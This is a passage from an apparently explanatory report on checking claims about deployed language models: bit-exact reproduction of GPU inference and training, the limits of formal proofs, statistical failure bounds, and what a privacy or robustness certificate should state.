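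Cankaya extended exact reproduction to a complete model. A CPU program predicted every bit of a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, including all 36 of its main layers. It needed tables of the GPU's approximate results for functions such as the exponential, one of them 4 gigabytes in size. In separate tests on real GPUs, Cankaya found that repeated runs were identical when these facts stayed the same:

- the GPU model, though not the individual card
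- the versions of the inference engine and numerical libraries
- the number format and the routine that handles compressed weights
- the way the software splits each layer across GPUs
- the batch size

Other requests in the batch affected the result only through their number, not their content. Most of these facts stay fixed while a service runs, so a provider has to log only one extra number for each pass, the batch size. The exception was one routine for compressed weights, which gave different answers on every run because it added results in whatever order they arrived. A provider would have to avoid such routines.

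When a verifier requires results to match exactly, a provider cannot dismiss a mismatch as rounding error. The mismatch is evidence that the provider did not run what it declared, because a different GPU or library would usually produce different last digits. A match shows only that the declared calculation took place, not that the evaluation was any good, and the verifier still needs the weights to check it.

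Some developers instead make results identical on different machines from the start. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieves this for a model's linear layers on three generations of Nvidia GPU. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses only whole numbers in the calculations that answer a prompt. But converting a model to whole numbers changes it, so the company should evaluate the converted version.

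Training can be repeatable too. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire training anyone can rerun, step by step, on several kinds of hardware, although its matrix multiplications were several times slower than usual. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed all 2,100 steps it tested in adapting models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and its repeatable arithmetic made each step take about 9% to 13% longer. An auditor who replays a private training run needs the random seed for the noise, but anyone with the seed can subtract the noise. The developer would therefore have to trust the auditor with the data and destroy the seed afterwards.

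### Proofs about behaviour

The most useful certificate would guarantee that a model never does some harmful thing, such as revealing a password. Existing verifiers are far from being able to prove this. Qwen3-8B is nearly 60 times the size of the image classifier on which PyRAT proved most properties in the 2026 competition, and those properties were much narrower. A proof about harmful answers would have to cover every prompt, not only small numerical changes to one input, as a robustness proof does. VaultGemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so there are about 10^54 possible ten-token prompts.

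Rounding makes the task even harder. Most verifiers prove properties of a network computed in exact arithmetic, and two of the methods that do allow for rounding don't extend to large language models. Murray's certifier excludes the smooth functions that language models use, and Yao and colleagues found it impractical to carry error bounds through a deep model. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also wouldn't settle which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, because rounding can change the result.

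A statistical bound is more realistic. An evaluator draws prompts at random from a defined collection, runs the deployed model and counts failures. If there are none in 10,000 prompts, the failure rate on that collection is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that receives a million prompts a day from the same collection could still fail up to about 300 times daily. The bound requires no assumptions about arithmetic, because the test includes whatever rounding occurs. But it applies only to the installation tested, so the evaluator should test under realistic load, with the batch sizes that real users will meet. It also doesn't cover prompts that an adversary chooses.

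The statistical claim also depends on the previous one. A bound measured in March applies in June only if the company still serves the same model in the same way. Checks such as DiFR or Cankaya's exact reproduction can provide evidence of that. If a check allows some tolerance, the failure rate could still change, and we can't tell from the tolerance by how much.

### What a certificate should state

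Official guidance gives assessors a starting point. NIST's guidelines on differential privacy ask them to look beyond ε to the unit of privacy, meaning whose data or how much of it the guarantee protects, and to the implementation. For robustness, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to choose and apply formal methods to neural networks. Applied to language models, the evidence on rounding suggests that a certificate should also give these details:

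| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether the proof covers an exact function, a simulation or the running program | VaultGemma's accounting covers ideal noise |
| Number format | The formats of the weights, the sums and any noise | In bfloat16 one model's score varied by 9 points, in single precision not at all |
| Order of operations | The GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, or a proof that covers every order | One prompt got 80 different answers in 1,000 runs |
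| Software versions | The inference engine, numerical libraries and routines for compressed weights | Cankaya found that major library updates changed intermediate results by 1% to 5% |
| Random source | The generator, the sampler and who holds the seed | A secure generator does not close gaps in the sampler |
| Assumptions | The rounding rule, the unit of privacy and who must be honest | Tensor Cores do not round to nearest |
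| Failure probability | The number, and whether it applies to one sum, one answer or a whole run | TAO's 99.93% applies to each sum |

Suppose a company has trained a model much as Google trained VaultGemma. A bad version of its claim would be: "Our model has certified differential privacy (ε = 2), so it cannot reveal anyone's data." This omits δ and the unit of privacy, presents a limit on leakage as a promise of none, and does not mention the program that added the noise. A better version would be:

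> Replacing any one 1,024-token training sequence with a blank changes the probability of any set of possible trained models by at most a factor of e^2, plus 1.1 · 10^−10. Text that appears in several sequences has weaker protection. The proof assumes exact gradient sums and ideal Gaussian noise. We summed the gradients and drew the noise in single precision on the hardware and library versions listed below. The noise came from a cryptographically secure generator whose seed we have destroyed. We have not proved that the rounded sums and noise meet the stated bound.

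A buyer should ask the company to remove the last sentence. To do so honestly, the company would need a sampler with a proof, as well as a bound on the rounding error in its gradient sums, and it would have to recalculate ε and δ with both.
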